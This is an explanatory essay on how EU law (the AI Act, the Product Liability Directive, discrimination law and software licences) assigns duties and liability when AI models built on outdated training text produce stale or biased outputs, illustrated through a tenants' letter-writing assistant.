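Whether a housing assistant counts as high-risk depends on who uses it and for what. The European Union's *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, lists housing assistance among the public benefits that vulnerable people depend on. The high-risk list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that decide, on behalf of a public authority, who gets such benefits. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that ranks applicants for social housing by income, household size, age, employment status and location. If a council used an old model for this, outdated assumptions about employment could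 affect who gets a home, and the full set of high-risk duties would apply.

The draft guidelines exclude a tool that helps job applicants adapt their CVs from the high-risk category, because the applicant controls it, not the employer. By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes a tenant's application letter probably isn't high-risk, so nobody has to monitor it, keep its logs or state its expected lifetime.

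A private landlord's system for sorting applications is harder to classify. The rule on public benefits doesn't cover it, but the list also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and the Commission's draft guidelines count credit scores that someone else uses to decide on access to housing. A landlords' association that treats home working as a sign of unstable income might well be assessing creditworthiness. The public consultation on the draft was due to close on June 23, 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

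### When someone who changes a system becomes its provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or any other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that is high-risk. A council that used the tenants' assistant to rank applicants for social housing would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

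The original provider must then help. Since the 2026 amendment, this explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and giving access for testing. The age of the training text could reasonably count as a known limitation. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms can therefore leave the council without this information.

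It is less clear which updates count as substantial. The Commission was still working on guidelines about this in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Until the Commission publishes them, a deployer that wants to correct an outdated norm in a high-risk system can't be sure whether the correction will make it the provider.

The rule for general-purpose models is more precise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly $6PD$, where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of words it processes (strictly, words and parts of words). Fine-tuning leaves $P$ unchanged, so the condition becomes

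$$\frac{6PD_{\text{new}}}{6PD_{\text{old}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion words, the volunteer would have to train it on more than 3.3 trillion words herself to become a provider. Training it three times on 500 letters of 300 words each comes to 450,000 words, about one seven-millionth of that amount.

This threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork. But it measures computation, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can noticeably change how a model describes families or jobs. The charity that fine-tuned a model on letters about repairs and the hobbyist who compressed the result would both fall far below the threshold, so neither would have to tell anyone what they changed or how old the base model was. Even above the threshold, the new provider only has to document its own modification. These guidelines aren't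 binding on courts, though the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

### What open releases are spared

*Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date and to give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its limitations. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the model's weights under a free and open-source licence, together with information on the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a category that normally includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

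The licence must let people use, modify and share the model freely, so one that prohibits certain uses, as the Gemma licence does, may not qualify. Developers of the most permissive releases are therefore allowed to tell users the least about a model's age, even though those are the releases that nobody can later recall. The public summary partly makes up for this if it shows roughly when people wrote the training text.

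Finished systems get a broader exemption. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act doesn't apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. The Act also places no deployer duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a tenant who runs a downloaded model at home to write her own letter has no duties under it. The volunteer writes letters on behalf of an advice office, so the personal-use exemption probably doesn't cover her.

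### Compensation for defective software

Breaches of the AI Act can lead to fines, but fines don't compensate injured people. They can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and older products remain under rules from 1985. Member states have to adopt the Directive into national law by the same date. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Germany and the Netherlands had published proposals as of March 2026.

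The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a company's servers. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely, although the manufacturer can try to disprove it.

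A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive provides compensation for only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Compensation can include pain and suffering resulting from such damage, if national law allows it. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't create liability on their own.

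Most outdated answers fail this test, as some invented cases show.

| What happens | Does the damage qualify? |
|---|---|
| A letter half apologises for home working, and the tenant is embarrassed | No |
| She loses the flat and pays more rent elsewhere | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An assistant uses an insulting term for a user's ethnic group | No, unless it causes a medically recognised injury |
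| A device gives outdated advice to someone in a mental health crisis, whose condition worsens | Yes, if a doctor certifies the injury |
| Medical software relies on an old assumption about race and delays treatment for kidney disease | Yes, if the delay harms the patient's health |

Even in the last two cases, the claimant would have to show that the product was unsafe, not just that people now prefer a different norm. The maker of the medical software could point to the researchers who still defend the older kidney equation. A manufacturer might also argue that the fault is in the text rather than the software, since the Directive doesn't treat information, such as the contents of e-books, as a product. A model's reply is hard to classify as either text or software, because the software composes the text.

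### Missing updates and the manufacturer's control

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed for safety and the product is still within their control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another company.

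Control also affects which year's expectations count. Courts consider the expectations at the time the product went on sale or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, at the time the control ended. Suppose a home device goes on sale in January 2027 and its manufacturer can update it until 2032. In 2029, clinicians abandon a common way of talking to people in crisis because it makes some of them worse. If the device still talks that way in 2031 and a user comes to harm, the manufacturer probably can't defend itself by saying the reply was acceptable in 2027.

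A manufacturer that leaves out the means to update a product has less control over it and might therefore face less liability. But courts also consider a product's expected lifespan, so a claimant could argue that a device people keep for a decade was defective from the start if it had no way to receive safety updates.

The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, so the manufacturer pays only after someone suffers damage. It may pay less if the injured owner negligently ignored an available update. A manufacturer can't avoid liability just by printing the model's cutoff date on the box, because a warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so developers can correct a norm without admitting that every earlier copy was unsafe.

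The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product goes on the market. If a car assistant stayed in service for twelve years, most new claims made in the last two would come too late. A substantial modification starts another ten-year period, which could discourage a manufacturer from replacing an old model. An update that only changed how letters describe home working would probably not count as substantial, because it wouldn't create a hazard or make one worse.

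The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a compressed model for free is therefore not liable under it, assuming that courts treat weights as software. If a device manufacturer builds that model into a product, the manufacturer, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

Companies that publish open weights can't rely on this exemption as easily. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A developer that asks for contact details before a download and later uses them to recommend a newer model might therefore lose the exemption, even if the recommendation helps users.

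### When an outdated norm is also unlawful

Discrimination law doesn't require an injury, so it can cover cases that product liability misses. The draft guidelines on high-risk AI cite *Feryn*, a 2008 case in which a Belgian equality body took a company to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an employer's discriminatory statements about prospective employees counted as discrimination, even without a formal recruitment procedure. The court ruled the same way in a later case brought by an Italian association of lawyers for LGBTI rights.

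Neither case involved AI, but the reasoning could apply to an employer's chatbot. Suppose a company's recruitment assistant runs on an old model and tells visitors that customers prefer staff from the majority ethnic group. A claimant could argue that the company has made a discriminatory statement about hiring, even if nobody has applied for a job. The company might reply that the statement came from the model. A court would have to decide whether that matters, but the excuse would be weak because the company chose the assistant and put it on its own website.

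The model's age would be no defence, because discrimination law compares how someone was treated with what the law requires, regardless of when the model picked up a prejudice. EU law on racial discrimination also covers housing and other services offered to the public. If the tenants' association's assistant wrote weaker letters for people with foreign names, those tenants could have a claim against the association. The usual defendant is the employer, landlord or service that dealt with the person, not the model's developer.

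Claimants may also find it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems. Equality bodies can ask market surveillance authorities for the documentation that the AI Act requires, and the authorities can demand it from the provider or deployer. The amended Act also lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but nobody has to check an ordinary assistant for bias.

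All this helps only where a norm has become law. From the day same-sex couples could marry in England and Wales, a pension scheme whose letters refused to recognise a man's husband had a legal problem, whatever its members thought. The law provided a fixed date and an authoritative answer, which surveys can't. The scheme would have to keep following the law even if public support for same-sex marriage later fell. An assistant that tracks opinion closely could therefore give unlawful answers.

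No comparable law requires landlords to regard home working as normal. Rejecting a tenant for it may be old-fashioned, but it is legal unless, for example, the tenant works from home because of a disability. The law doesn't generally protect people for having had a career break, but a system that marks them down can discriminate indirectly against women if the employer has no good justification. Reviewers of an old model would do well to check such borderline norms first, since a habit that seems merely dated may already be unlawful.

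### What contracts and licences add

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which many open-weight models use, provide software "as is" and without a warranty. Someone who downloads a model on those terms has no contractual right to an update. Hosted services mainly promise to give notice before they shut a model down, not to keep its social norms current.

Under the product liability rules, no disclaimer or other contract term can exclude or reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. For instance, a device manufacturer may agree not to recover its losses from a small firm that supplied the defective software.

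Consumer law comes closer to requiring updates. Since 2022, EU rules have required sellers of apps and connected devices to supply the updates needed to keep these products in line with the contract and buyers' reasonable expectations. The owner of a letter-writing device might argue that she expected its letters to follow current manners. The seller could reply that the device still writes correct letters and that people disagree about manners. Her claim would be easier to win if the advertising had promised letters that suit today's landlords.

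For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the system's provider and whoever supplies the model inside it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This assistance doesn't have to include retraining. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the developer of an open general-purpose model could sign an agreement with every company that has downloaded its weights.

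The tenants' association could ask for more in its own contract with the software firm. It might require the firm to report the model's training cutoff each year, forward the developer's retirement notices and test twenty letters before and after any change. If the firm skipped the test, the association could claim for breach of contract without proving which norm was current.

### Who could face a fine or a claim

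The table applies these rules to the three forms of the housing assistant, assuming that it only writes letters for tenants and that the product rules of December 2026 apply.

| Form and party | Possible fine | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: developer | For missing or outdated model documentation | Injury caused by defective software |
| Hosted model: tenants' association | For breaches of high-risk duties, if it starts using the assistant to help decide who gets social housing | Discrimination in its service |
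| Home device: manufacturer | For breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act's security duties, once they apply | Injury caused by the device, including by missing safety updates |
| Open-weight model: developer | For having no copyright policy or training summary | Injury, if the release was commercial |
| Open-weight model: advice office | The same as for the tenants' association | Discrimination in its service |

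None of these entries covers the letter with its half-apology for home working. The tenant could try a claim under national negligence or contract law, which the Directive leaves in place. But she would have to show that the association owed her a more up-to-date letter and that she lost the flat because of the apology. The second point would be hard to prove, because landlords rarely give reasons and may have had thirty other applicants.

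Several other cases also seem to escape every rule. A private employer can keep using an exempt hiring system that penalises a lawful but old-fashioned trait. A hobbyist can publish a new model built from an old one without stating the old model's age. A family can keep an unsupported device that insults visitors without injuring anyone.

A legal duty to disclose when a model's training text was written would at least cover hobbyists, and regulators would not have to decide which social norms are current.
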